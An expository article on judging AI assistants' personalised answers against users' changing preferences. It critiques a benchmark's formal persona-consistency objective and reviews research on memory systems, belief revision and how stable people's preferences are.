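# Judging an assistant's answers against a user's changing preferences, and defining persona consistency formally

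## What it means to judge an answer against a persona state

Many AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, now keep information about a user from one conversation to the next and draw on it when they answer. Over months, this information builds into a record of the person's tastes, job, family, plans and earlier requests. The assistant's record at time t is the user's persona state, written S_t, and each new conversation can change it. To judge an answer against a persona state is to ask whether it suits the user the record describes. But people's preferences change, and the record can lag behind them, so an answer that suits the recorded description may not suit the actual person.

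Ana, an invented user, tells her assistant in January that she likes detailed explanations. In April she mentions that she has started working night shifts, and in May she asks how to choose a mortgage. The assistant could write two pages on fixed and variable rates, loan terms, fees and early-repayment charges, with worked examples, or six lines naming the figures to compare first. Her January remark supports the longer answer. The night shifts might support the shorter one if she now reads her messages during a work break, but she has not said that she does. Either answer could be wrong, depending on the standard used to judge it.

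### What an assistant keeps, and how it uses it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Companies train it on a very large body of writing, then on examples and feedback that teach it to answer requests. An assistant is such a model behind a chat window, usually with tools such as web search. Chatting with it does not change the network. Companies may train later versions on users' chats, but that is not how an assistant recalls one person's tastes. Information about Ana can therefore affect the answer in May only if it is in the text the model receives then. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, software called a memory system stores notes about a user, updates them and places some of them next to the new question.

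Conditioning a response on a persona state means letting that state change the probabilities of possible responses. Write p(r | x) for the probability that the model gives response r to question x, and p(r | x, S_t) for the probability when the persona state S_t is also part of the input. If S_t contains the note "prefers detailed explanations", a long answer about mortgages becomes more likely. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, shows this effect by comparing answers with and without memory. When asked what to buy for automatic flash exposure in "my underwater photography setup", the model without memory gave a general shopping list, while the model with memory named one flash trigger that fits the user's camera, housing and flash.

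Conditioning an answer on a user's record guarantees only that the record influenced the answer, and that influence may be bad. Google concedes this about Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's other Google data. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes coffee shops, asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. The answer is bad even though the recorded preference is true and the answer makes full use of it.

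Companies differ in what they put in the record. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, wrote notes during a conversation, mostly in response to strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that compiles notes from the chat history. The 2026 version also updates the notes as time passes, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to the past tense. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the material can include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary, but it leaves things out, so Ana could not be sure of seeing everything that shaped her answer.

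Claude's record is a set of topics that it saves as the user chats. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. By default they exclude health, religious belief, politics and similar matters, and some things, such as immigration status, are never saved. A separate function searches old chats on request. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a conversation does not delete the notes made from it, so a note about Ana's love of detail can remain after the only evidence for it has been deleted.

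Google's assistant accepts facts and standing instructions from the user, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car," both examples from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Personal Intelligence, which users have to switch on, adds Gmail, Photos, YouTube and search history. Venkatachary explains that one person's emails and photos are often orders of magnitude larger than the million tokens (words or parts of words) the model can take in, so software picks out and condenses what seems relevant to the question. Copilot merges related notes and updates outdated ones, according to Microsoft. In all these products, the model's answer is based on a selection of the user's information, so the answer Ana gets in May depends on whether that selection includes text from January, April, both or neither.

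### Four standards for the same answer

It is easy to confuse what Ana said, what the assistant recorded, what she now prefers and what is good for her. The answer in May can fit any one of these but not another.

We can infer less about her preferences from the transcript than it seems. She said "I like detailed explanations" but didn't specify which subjects she meant or how long the preference would last. Her remark about night shifts isn't evidence of how long she wants answers to be. It might be more relevant to their content, since some lenders treat shift premiums differently from basic pay.

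What the assistant recorded is a further step away from the user's actual preferences, and the user usually did not ask for it to be stored. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no request to store anything. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found the same in over 95% of cases among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both studies identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this", so they would miss unusually worded requests, but they would have to miss a great many to change the result much.

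Most of the entries seem faithful. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each entry with the user's whole history, and it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Their headline figure, that 84% of entries are grounded in what users wrote, is based on word overlap and counts earlier memories as part of the history. The overlap is 47% when entries are compared with the triggering message alone. One of the weakly supported entries, "User likes Nirvana", came from a user who typed "Give me bands like Nirvana". That inference is small and probably correct. Zaman and Hoque report worse ones, in which symptoms that users mentioned in passing were recorded as lasting traits.

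Suppose Ana's assistant has stored "works nights, prefers short answers", but she never said she prefers short answers. A six-line answer about mortgages would fit the record and have no support in the transcript, yet it might still be exactly what she wants. The record might also contain the note from January. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's admission that saved memories "could also contradict one another". When they do, no answer can fit the whole record.

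Ana's actual user state, written u_t, is what she now prefers. A system can infer it only from what she says and does, and even accurate evidence can mislead. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini may conclude that he loves golf, when he actually goes because he loves his son. Venkatachary lists similar faults: concert suggestions for someone who bought heavy metal tickets as a present for a brother, an anniversary dinner proposed after the couple has separated, and a steakhouse recommended a week after the user said "I don't usually eat steak". The photos, the ticket receipt and the old anniversary are all genuine, so more careful note-taking would not have helped much. The system drew the wrong conclusion from them, or circumstances had changed since. In the steak case, the user had stated the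 preference and the system missed it.

Ana may want less detail than she used to because she no longer has free evenings, or she may want more because a mortgage matters more than most of what people ask a chatbot about. She may not know which until she sees the answer.

What is good for her can differ from all of this. Suppose she does want a six-line answer, and it omits the early-repayment charge. She is pleased with it, takes out the loan, moves house two years later and pays the charge. The answer fitted u_t in May but served her badly. A two-page answer can also serve her badly if she asks for it and then never reads it.

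Real records raise the same problem. Dash and colleagues print an entry about a user who "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because doctors are hard to reach and money is short. An assistant that gave medical advice more freely because of this entry would be following the record, and very likely the user's wishes. Whether that is good for the user is a medical and ethical question that can't be settled from the record. A record can also omit relevant facts because they are sensitive. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will take into account in recipes once the user allows it to store sensitive topics. With that setting off, a recipe containing wheat can be consistent with the whole record and still be unsafe for a user with the allergy.

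An answer can also fail to match the record itself. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives results from OpenAI's own tests, in which adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. That is a large gain, but the failure rate was still more than a quarter. Since tests of this kind are based on the final answer, a failure may mean that the system never wrote the note or that the model had the note and ignored it. If Ana got a six-line answer in May, she could not tell from reading it whether the note was missing, the model had ignored it, or the assistant had correctly taken her night shifts into account.

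### Reward, policy and alignment

A reward is a number that scores a response. Developers use rewards in training to make high-scoring responses more likely, and they can also use them in tests. For Ana, the relevant score is the user-conditioned reward R(x, r; u_t), which measures how well response r to question x serves a user whose actual state is u_t.

OpenAI describes a simpler test, in which the model is "rewarded" for correctly using a known fact about the user, such as which camera she owns. A developer can score this test because the fact is recorded. Nobody can look up u_t, so any score for the length of the answer Ana receives depends on a guess about her.

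A policy is a rule for what the assistant does in every situation. For a language model with memory, the policy is the full set of probabilities p(r | x, S_t), across all questions and all records. The assistant has access to S_t but not to u_t, so it treats two users with identical notes and the same question the same way, whatever each of them wants. If seven in ten people with Ana's notes would prefer six lines, then giving six lines is the better policy, even though it is wrong for the other three. Ana may be one of those three, so the assistant may make the best possible use of the record and still give her the wrong answer.

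Alignment is the agreement between what an AI system does and what people want or value, and also the research field that tries to bring it about. The definition doesn't specify whose wants count or at what time. With one user and one assistant, it is mostly clear whose wants count, but the question of time remains. OpenAI says good memory carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current. These criteria cover what Ana said, what the assistant recorded and, as far as a record can, what she prefers now, but not what is good for her.

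### The user's persona and the assistant's character

The older and more common use of "persona consistency" is about a character the model plays, not a user like Ana. Developers often tell a model to play someone, such as a figure in a game or a patient for trainee doctors, and want it to stay in character. In *EduPersona* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the characters are virtual pupils, each with one of ten personality types, and persona consistency is the degree to which a pupil keeps its assigned traits and style over a long dialogue. *Beyond Static Persona Consistency* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows a character's mood to shift under stress but keeps its identity fixed, including its "current circumstances".

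The two uses are easy to confuse because in both, a description of a person in the model's input changes its output. Zhu and colleagues write the pupil's reply as a probability conditioned on the teacher's words, the dialogue so far, the subject and the persona, which has the same form as p(r | x, S_t).

The standard of success is very different, though. An author's description of a character is correct by definition, so a reply that departs from it is a mistake. Ana is a user, so when she and her description disagree, the description has to change. The night shifts she started in April are the sort of circumstance that Qi and colleagues hold constant. An assistant told to play a curt butler could also stay perfectly in character and still fail Ana, if she still wanted her two pages.

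The user's sense of the phrase is the one that applies to her mortgage question. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in testing memory systems for "persona consistency over time". The paper defines a persona state as a user's changing preferences together with a memory of past events. A formal persona-consistency objective is a rule for picking the answer that best fits such a state.

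## The formal definition of persona consistency

Liu and colleagues reach their objective through five definitions, and the formulas are the same in the March 2026 paper and its later revision. They wrote the definitions for a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing systems, with invented users and conversations. Their symbols include the letter u to identify the user. Ana is the only user here, so we can drop that letter, which also avoids confusion with u_t, her actual user state.

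### The five definitions, filled in for Ana

The definition starts with a user profile with three parts, {D, I, E}. D is the demographic description, which in the benchmark's data includes age, country, education, employment and marital status. I is the set of the user's interests, each a topic domain such as books or finance. E lists the user's interactions with the assistant in chronological order. For Ana, D might record that she is 34 and employed. If her January conversation was about a broken boiler, then I contains home repairs, work and finance. E contains her conversations from January, April and May.

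Each entry in E is an interaction event, e_t = (τ_t, dom_t, C_t, Φ_t), where τ_t (tau) is the type of event, dom_t is the set of domains it touches, C_t is the dialogue as a series of questions and answers, and Φ_t (phi) is the set of preferences the user reveals, openly or by implication. There are three types of event. An emergence event is the user's first conversation in a domain and sets the initial preferences there. A supplement event is a later conversation that refines, modifies or deepens them. A task event is a question that tests whether the assistant uses what came before, so its C_t contains only the question and its Φ_t is empty by definition.

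| t | Type τ_t | Domain dom_t | Dialogue C_t | Preferences Φ_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (January) | emergence | home repairs | boiler questions, with "I like detailed explanations" | likes detailed explanations |
| 2 (April) | emergence | work | mentions starting night shifts | unclear |
| 3 (May) | task | finance | asks how to choose a mortgage | empty |

Two of these cells raise problems. In April Ana reported a life event but stated no preference, so whoever fills in Φ_2 has to decide whether the night shifts changed what she wants. And if she had asked in May, "Briefly, how do I choose a mortgage?", the question itself would have revealed a preference, which the definition doesn't allow for. Each preference in the benchmark's data also has a domain, a category and a content, as in "Books-Favourite Authors-Michael Crichton". Under this scheme, her January remark would be a preference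 about home repairs, and it would be unclear whether it applies to mortgages.

The persona state at time t is S_t = f(C_1, …, C_t), where the aggregator f takes all the dialogues up to time t and returns a text. For Ana, S_3 might read: "Likes detailed explanations. Has worked nights since April." For a language model without a memory system, f is the identity function, which returns the transcripts unchanged.

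Then comes the persona-consistency objective:

a = argmax P(a' | q_t, S_t), subject to S_t = f(C_1, …, C_t).

Here q_t is the current question, a' is any candidate answer, and P(a' | q_t, S_t) is the probability of that answer given the question and the persona state. The argmax operator selects the most probable candidate as a. If the two pages on mortgages are more probable than the six lines, a is the two pages. A sentence after the formula adds that a should satisfy "the joint constraints" of the demographic attributes in D and all the preference updates in Φ_1 to Φ_t.

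The last definition describes a memory system, M, by two operations. ADD takes the finished conversations and updates S_t. SEARCH takes the question and a number k and returns s_t, the k items in S_t that seem most relevant. The objective conditions the answer on all of S_t, but an assistant with a memory system conditions it on s_t, so the two can favour different answers. With k = 1, for example, the search for Ana's mortgage question might return the note about night shifts, and the model would then answer without the note from January. Liu and colleagues measure a memory system by the "utility" of s_t in answering the question, but the definitions do not specify what utility is.

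### Whose probability

The paper introduces the formula with the words "the model P seeks to optimize the objective". Taken literally, this makes P the probability that the model under test gives to each answer. A model that always outputs its most probable answer then meets the objective perfectly, whatever that answer is. If one assistant's most probable reply to Ana is the two pages and another's is the six lines, both meet the objective. So does a third that has never learned to use notes, for which P(a' | q_t, S_t) equals P(a' | q_t), and which sends everyone the same leaflet about mortgages. Comparing the probabilities of their top answers would not help to rank the three, since a high probability only means that the model is likely to produce that exact wording. A model that gave one stock sentence a probability of 1 in reply to every question would rank first.

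Even for a single model, the most probable text is often a bad one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of methods for generating text with language models, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it almost never occurs, because sequences with about 51 heads are far more numerous, though each is less probable. The survey also cites Stahlberg and Byrne, who searched for a translation system's most probable output and often got an empty text.

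Length matters for the same reason. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it usually shrinks as the text grows. If each token has a probability of about one half, a reply of 100 tokens has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a reply of 1,000 tokens about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Given Ana's January note, a model might put 90% of its probability on long answers, spread over countless wordings, and the most probable answer could still be a short one. The note would then have changed the model's behaviour almost completely without changing the argmax. Assistants usually avoid this problem by drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities, but the formula uses the argmax.

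### Fitting a wrong record

Even if P measured how well an answer fits the record, an unfounded note, such as one saying that Ana prefers short answers when she never expressed that preference, would still count in favour of a six-line answer. This is because the objective does not include u_t.

The formalization in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) has what the objective lacks. It defines the user's true preferences and the agent's memory of them as separate quantities, which correspond to u_t and S_t. The agent chooses its action based on its memory, but the true preferences determine the best action. The loss in a round is 0 if the agent takes the best action and 1 if it does not, and the agent's goal is to keep the total loss small.

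Liang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that serves drinks to a user called Kate. On the first day, it asks what she likes and learns that she likes Coke. On the second, it brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third, it follows its notes and brings tea, but Kate now prefers coffee. Bringing tea was correct according to the robot's notes but a mistake according to Kate's current preferences. Liang and colleagues call an agent in this position "confidently wrong". An agent with a new user and an empty memory, by contrast, can notice that it doesn't know what the user prefers and ask.

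They also prove that accepting correction after acting reduces mistakes. Suppose the user's preferences change at most K times in T rounds, and the notes otherwise leave no doubt about what to do. An agent that never accepts correction after acting makes a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to T, because it has the same information before and after a change and so can't detect the error from its notes. An agent that updates its memory at the first mistake after each change makes about K mistakes in all. This second result assumes that the user objects and that the objection identifies the right action. Kate can object because she can see that she has the wrong drink, but Ana may read six lines about mortgages and never find out what the two pages would have told her.

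Another weakness is that the definition puts no condition on f. A developer could make an assistant more consistent by having it record less, because no answer can conflict with an empty S_t.

### Preferences that cannot all hold at once

The sentence about joint constraints comes closest to a standard outside the model, but it is not part of the mathematics. The maximum is taken over every possible answer, and neither D nor any Φ appears in the formula or among the inputs of f, so nothing ensures that the most probable answer satisfies the constraints. It is also unclear what it would mean for an answer to satisfy the fact that Ana is 34.

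Read literally, the sentence often sets a requirement that no answer can meet. Suppose that in June Ana writes, "Keep answers short from now on." Φ_1 contains a preference for detail, the new Φ_4 contains a preference for brevity, and if both apply to all subjects, no answer satisfies both. Later conversations cannot fix this, because each adds a Φ without removing any earlier one. The longer Ana uses the assistant, the more likely it becomes that every possible answer will break a constraint.

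Logicians studied this problem long before assistants existed. Their standard theory of how a rational agent should revise its beliefs is called AGM, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Camargo (2026) explains in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that if a new belief is compatible with the old ones, the agent simply adds it, along with whatever follows. Otherwise the agent has to give up some old beliefs. AGM sets conditions on the result but does not determine which beliefs to give up, so the agent also needs some ranking of its beliefs.

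A persona state resembles what *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a belief base, which is a finite list of explicit beliefs rather than the infinite set of everything that follows from them. Removing one note from such a list may leave behind others that depended on it. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for outdated memories, tests whether systems can detect this when the user never mentions the connection. For example, Ana's night shifts might undermine a note that she is free for evening phone calls, even though she has not withdrawn it.

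AGM revision always accepts the new belief, which is too permissive for remarks in a chat. "Just the short version today, I'm on the bus" should not erase the preference Ana stated in January. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) builds its test histories from explicit operations, including value updates, scoped exceptions and retractions. If Ana says "Keep answers short from now on", that is a value update. "Keep it short when I write at night" is a scoped exception, which leaves the old preference in force by day. "Forget what I said about detail" is a retraction, which leaves the assistant with no preference from her about length. A plain set of preferences such as Φ_t does not record which operation the user performed.

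*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit rule for when a message should change the recorded preferences. The system keeps a probability for each possible value of each preference, for example 90% that Ana wants detail and 10% that she wants brevity. When a message arrives, the system estimates whether it is relevant to the preference, how ambiguous it is and how much it conflicts with the record. It then commits the evidence, defers it or ignores it, and changes the probabilities only when it commits. For example, it should commit an instruction that starts "from now on" and ignore one limited to today.

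Their argument against revising at every message is a short calculation. Suppose that Ana still wants detail, but one message in ten happens to suggest brevity and multiplies the odds in favour of brevity by about 1.65, while the other nine leave the odds unchanged. If the odds start at nine to one in favour of detail, they will on average be even after about 44 messages, although nothing about Ana has changed. A system that never revised would avoid this error, but it would keep sending her two pages after June. The remark about night shifts is an intermediate case, and Zhang and colleagues' rule would probably defer it. The system keeps no lasting record of deferred evidence, so the remark would count in May only if the April conversation were still part of the input.

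Other researchers use different rules. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark built from records of what people did online, treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change. That is sensible for clicks, but it would mean Ana has to repeat her June instruction several times before it counts. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) checks each answer against a list of valid information to include and a list of invalidated information to leave out, instead of requiring the answer to satisfy everything. It lowers the score for any obsolete information the answer uses. This is a better form for the constraint, but somebody still has to decide which list January's remark belongs on. The same answer to Ana can pass under one of these rules and fail under another, so an objective that mentions "preference updates" has no definite meaning until it specifies a rule.

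### What is fixed, and what counts as a state

The "static user profile" that Liu and colleagues contrast with the evolving persona state can also change. E, its list of events, grows with every conversation. An emergence event is by definition the user's first discovery of a domain, so either I, the list of interests, grows too, or it already included Ana's interest in mortgages in January, before she first showed it in May. D contains employment status, which a new job can change.

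The definitions probably treat the profile as fixed because they describe simulated users, whose whole story is written before the first conversation. An assistant in use doesn't have the user's whole story in advance. Moving E out of the profile would be easy, but D and I would also need dates, or a statement that they describe the user on one particular day.

The persona state has the opposite problem when f is the identity, because S_t is then just the conversation history. This is mathematically legitimate. In the theory of decisions under partial information, an information state is a summary that can replace everything the agent has observed. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) calls the complete history a trivial information state, and *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) states that "compression is optional". A summary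 cannot contain more information about Ana than the transcripts f made it from.

The objection is that the word "persona" then adds nothing to the definition. Ana's transcript contains "I like detailed explanations" and, from June, "Keep answers short from now on", but no statement of what she prefers now. To be consistent with it, an assistant first has to work out what the two sentences together imply. Part of that interpretation happens in f if f writes notes, and all of it happens in P if f is the identity. The same formula covers both cases, so a failure of "persona consistency" may come from a bad summary in one system and a misreading of the full transcript in another.

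The definition could also use a test from decision theory for whether a summary is good enough. According to *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), a summary counts as an information state if it is sufficient for evaluating performance and sufficient for predicting itself. For Ana, the first condition means that, given the notes, nothing else in the transcripts would change the estimate of how well an answer will serve her. The notes "likes detailed explanations" and "works nights" may well fail this condition, since they omit that the first came from a remark about a boiler four months earlier. The second condition means that the present notes contain everything from the past that would help predict the next ones. But nobody can apply the first condition without a measure of how well an answer serves the user, which the objective lacks.

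### The equation as a description of a task

Liu and colleagues may not have meant the formula to be taken this literally. Their text asks for a response that "maximizes alignment with the user's evolved persona state", which is a reasonable description of a task, and the formula may just be shorthand for it. On this reading, P is an ideal distribution that is the same for every system, and each system's own probabilities are an attempt to match it. A simulated user does the actual judging, deciding whether an answer is satisfactory based on the preference labels Φ_t, which the system under test never sees.

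Most of the objections become much weaker. Two systems can be ranked by how often their answers agree with the labels. A wrong answer no longer counts as correct because it matches a wrong record, since the labels do not come from the record. Reversals are also less of a problem inside the benchmark than outside it. The instructions for generating dialogues forbid the user to bring up any preference that is not on a supplied list, which leaves little room for a real change of mind. When a user does waver, the rule for replacing one preference with another is in the labels, not in the definition. In one conversation, a user plans to set up a group chat on Facebook Messenger, then decides WhatsApp would be better, and the label lists only WhatsApp.

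This reading requires us to specify what the ideal distribution covers. It could give the probability that a good assistant would write a particular text, but then the problem with the most probable text returns. Yoshida and Goyal (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that the most probable text can be degenerate even when the model has no error, if the writing it describes includes a tiny amount of repetitive noise. Suppose that good assistants reply to Ana's question with the same one-line apology once in a thousand times, and otherwise with one of a million equally likely good answers. The apology is then about a thousand times more probable than any single good answer. Yoshida and Goyal propose looking for the most probable text among those without the defect, for instance among texts of a given length, and they find that this gives more fluent and relevant results. Restricting the length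 is hard to apply to Ana's case, because the right length is what is in dispute.

Alternatively, P could give the probability that an answer suits the user best. This avoids the difficulty about wording, but it needs a definition of "best" that refers to the actual user, such as the user-conditioned reward R(x, r; u_t).

It also needs labels, which real users do not come with. *FleetPilot* (2026) describes a user's history as providing observations of what the user now prefers, not a complete specification. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) conclude in *HorizonBench* that the same history can fit several sequences of user states, so nobody can establish the correct response from real conversations. They avoid this problem by choosing the states first and generating the conversations from them. Ana's transcript up to May could mean that she has wanted detail all along, that she has wanted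 brevity since April, or that she wants detail about boilers but only the figures about money. If she were a simulated user, her script would specify which is true. For a real user, the charitable reading gives the objective a meaning, but nobody could look up whether an answer meets it.

### What an adequate definition has to specify

- The actual user state u_t and the persona state S_t as separate quantities, with errors counted against u_t.
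- A score for answers that does not depend on the probabilities of the model being judged, and that rates an answer by how well it serves the user.
- A rule for when a later remark replaces an earlier preference, limits it to some situations or leaves it alone, and for what happens to notes that depended on the old one.
- Which facts about the user may change, with dates, and which of them the system is allowed to see at time t.
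- What the aggregator must preserve, and whether the answer is conditioned on the whole persona state or only on the part that a search returns.
- What counts as evidence about u_t when the history fits several user states, and whether asking the user which one is right is itself an acceptable answer.

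## Fixed profiles and changing states

Suppose that one night in June Ana asks about home insurance and adds, "Can you give me the short version?" Her persona state still contains the note that she likes detailed explanations. The assistant should replace that note, add an exception to it or leave it alone, depending on what has changed, but Ana doesn't say whether she means tonight or from now on.

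### Three explanations of one remark

Ana's preferences may not have changed. Her January remark was about a boiler, and she may have wanted short answers about money all along. In that case, the assistant has learned more about an old preference, so S_t should change even though u_t has not. The assistant should limit the note to home repairs. If it sent her two pages about mortgages in May, that answer was already wrong when she received it.

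Or she may just be tired. Preferences can vary around a usual level depending on the situation, and hers may return to that level once she has slept. The assistant should answer briefly tonight and keep the note, perhaps adding to it that she likes short answers late at night.

It is also possible that two months of night shifts have permanently changed what she wants. If so, the assistant should replace the note and record the date, because long answers suited her in January but don't now.

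| What happened | Actual user state u_t | Tonight's answer | The note about detail | An insurance question after a restful holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant learned more about a fixed preference | same as in January | short | limit it to home repairs | short |
| Ana varies with the situation | different tonight, then back to usual | short | keep it, perhaps with an exception | long |
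| Ana changed lastingly | different since the spring | short | replace it and add a date | short |

The short answer is right tonight in every case, so a test of tonight's answer alone could not show whether the assistant had understood her. The mistakes appear later. If the assistant takes tiredness for a lasting change, she gets six lines in August when she has a free afternoon and wants to understand her policy. If her preference has changed for good and the assistant assumes she was only tired, she has to repeat her request every time.

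### A usual level and a passing state

Psychologists describe variation around a usual level with latent state-trait theory, which splits each observation of a person into three parts. In the notation of Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*,

ψ = τ + σ + ε.

Here ψ (psi) is what we observe on one occasion. The trait τ (tau) is the person's usual level, the state σ (sigma) is the departure from it in this situation, and ε (epsilon) is measurement error. Suppose Ana's wish for detail is usually 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and tiredness lowers it by 3 points tonight. Her actual wish is then 3, but an assistant that misreads her message might observe 2 or 4.

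The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of all variation that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + Var(σ) + Var(ε)).

Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. An ICC of 1 means that each person gives the same result on every occasion, and an ICC of 0 means that people don't differ in their usual levels.

The ICC can be used to judge how much an assistant can conclude from a single remark. Under standard statistical assumptions, the best estimate of Ana's usual level is the average for all users, plus the ICC times the difference between her remark and that average. If the average is 4, her January remark counts as a 7 and the ICC is 0.3, the estimate is 4.9. Three such remarks on separate occasions would raise it to about 5.7. But tonight's answer should fit τ + σ, not just τ, so tonight's remark deserves more weight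 in choosing the answer than in revising the record of her usual level. The size of that difference depends on how the rest of the variation divides between state and error.

In this form, the theory can't represent lasting change, because τ is constant. The model behind HorizonBench can. Li and colleagues represent u_t as a list of preference values, which stays the same from one conversation to the next until a life event changes several related values at once. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct frameworks. But the model has no temporary states, such as being tired one evening, so a test based on it can't show whether an assistant mistakes a mood for a permanent change.

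Some simulated users have moods. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each user a static profile, with background and personality, and a dynamic profile, with goals and levels of trust, emotion and patience that can change at every turn. These users can lose patience, but they can't develop new tastes because the static profile never changes.

We could combine the models by letting τ jump when a life event occurs. A request for brevity could then come from an old trait that the assistant had misjudged, a new trait, a passing state or a misreading. We can't distinguish these from one observation, but observations in different situations can help. If Ana also asks for short answers on mornings when she is rested, tiredness is not the explanation.

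### How much of what people show is stable

Harry and colleagues tried to measure the trait's share in ordinary writing. They took 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user and each from a different forum, and scored every post on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. They extracted features from the posts with SEANCE, a program that matches words against psychological dictionaries, and separately with LangExtract, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out and interpret revealing phrases. GPT-4o then used each set of features to fill in the questionnaires as if it were the post's author.

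The ICC averaged 0.26 with one method and 0.28 with the other. Harry and colleagues conclude that only 26 to 28% of the variation lies between people, and that the other 72 to 74% is "state". But their calculation doesn't separate state from error, so the 72 to 74% includes both. A scoring method that assigned numbers at random would also produce a lot of variation within each person.

Random scores would produce much the same ICC. The average of three random scores differs between people by chance, and a simple formula counts those differences as trait. An average of three has a third of the variance of a single score, so pure noise gives (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having only three posts per user inflates the trait's share, and they call 26% "likely an upper bound". Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, later corrected for this and found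 that, averaged across the five personality scales, only 1.3% of the variation was between people. The simple formula would turn a true share of 1.3% into about 26%, so nearly all of the original figure seems to be an artefact.

This also undermines Harry and colleagues' argument against noise, which is that noise would have given more scattered results across 26 such different scales. Uncorrected noise would give about 25% on every scale, usually to within a percentage point or two, and their results range from 25 to 31%. They also found that 95% of users fell into at least two of six psychological types across their three posts. If the types were equally common and each post got one at random, 97% of users would do so.

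The two extraction methods also disagree. On single scales, their scores for the same posts correlate at only about 0.06 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Harry and colleagues attribute this to calibration, but a calibration difference that only shifts or stretches one set of scores wouldn't change the correlation. The correlation is much higher, 0.71, when they compare each post's whole 26-scale profile. This may overstate the agreement, because they appear to have used scores that they had not yet put on a common scale. If both methods rate almost everyone higher on kindness than on gambling, their profiles will be similar no matter who wrote the post.

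No human rater checked the profiles either. Both methods found the expected differences between forums in all five comparisons the researchers specified, such as more anxiety in posts about depression and more concern with security in posts about personal finance. The scores therefore contain some information, but these results may only show that GPT-4o can identify a post's topic.

A corrected share of 1% probably means that one Reddit post, scored in this way, reveals almost nothing about a person's stable personality, not that people have none. The psychologist William Fleeson gathered better evidence by having the same people report on their behaviour many times. Harry and colleagues give his ICCs as typically 0.20 to 0.40, so people vary a great deal around their usual levels. Neither Fleeson's work nor the Reddit study measured how much people's wishes about an assistant's answers vary.

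### What happens to preferences after an event

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to decide how often a life event should change a simulated user's preferences. In seven surveys, about two weeks apart, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences, on topics such as spicy food, crowds and planning ahead. Each time, they also named something new they planned to do within two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

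In 470 cases, the event had happened or was underway and the participant had given all the ratings. Li and colleagues count an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of these events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%), and the ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average. Li and colleagues set the corresponding probability in their generator at 15%.

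At this rate, an assistant that rewrote its notes after every life event would usually be wrong. If the rate applied to Ana, her night shifts would be a weak reason to delete the note about detail. Even if her wish for detail were one of the six preferences she expected the new job to affect, the chance that it moved as part of such a change would be about 8%, because on average only 2.6 of the six ratings moved.

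The share of events that changed preferences depends heavily on the definition, though. It is 69.6% if a move of one point is enough, 45.7% for two points and 6.6% for four. Ratings can also move for no particular reason. If each of the six ratings independently had a 13% chance of shifting by three points regardless of the event, about 17.5% of events would still meet the definition. A comparison with events that never took place would help account for this. Participants did report delays and cancellations, but Li and colleagues leave those cases out of their estimate.

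The estimate doesn't separate lasting change from a passing state either. It compares ratings two weeks apart, and someone who has just come back from a crowded festival may dislike crowds for a fortnight and then recover. Later surveys repeated the questions about earlier events, so the data could show which changes lasted, but the 17.5% figure doesn't use those repeated answers. The participants had also planned these experiences and chosen the preferences that might be affected, whereas people don't plan an illness or a redundancy. Of the 160 participants, 159 were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The study is good evidence that most planned events aren't followed by large shifts, but much weaker evidence of how often events cause such shifts.

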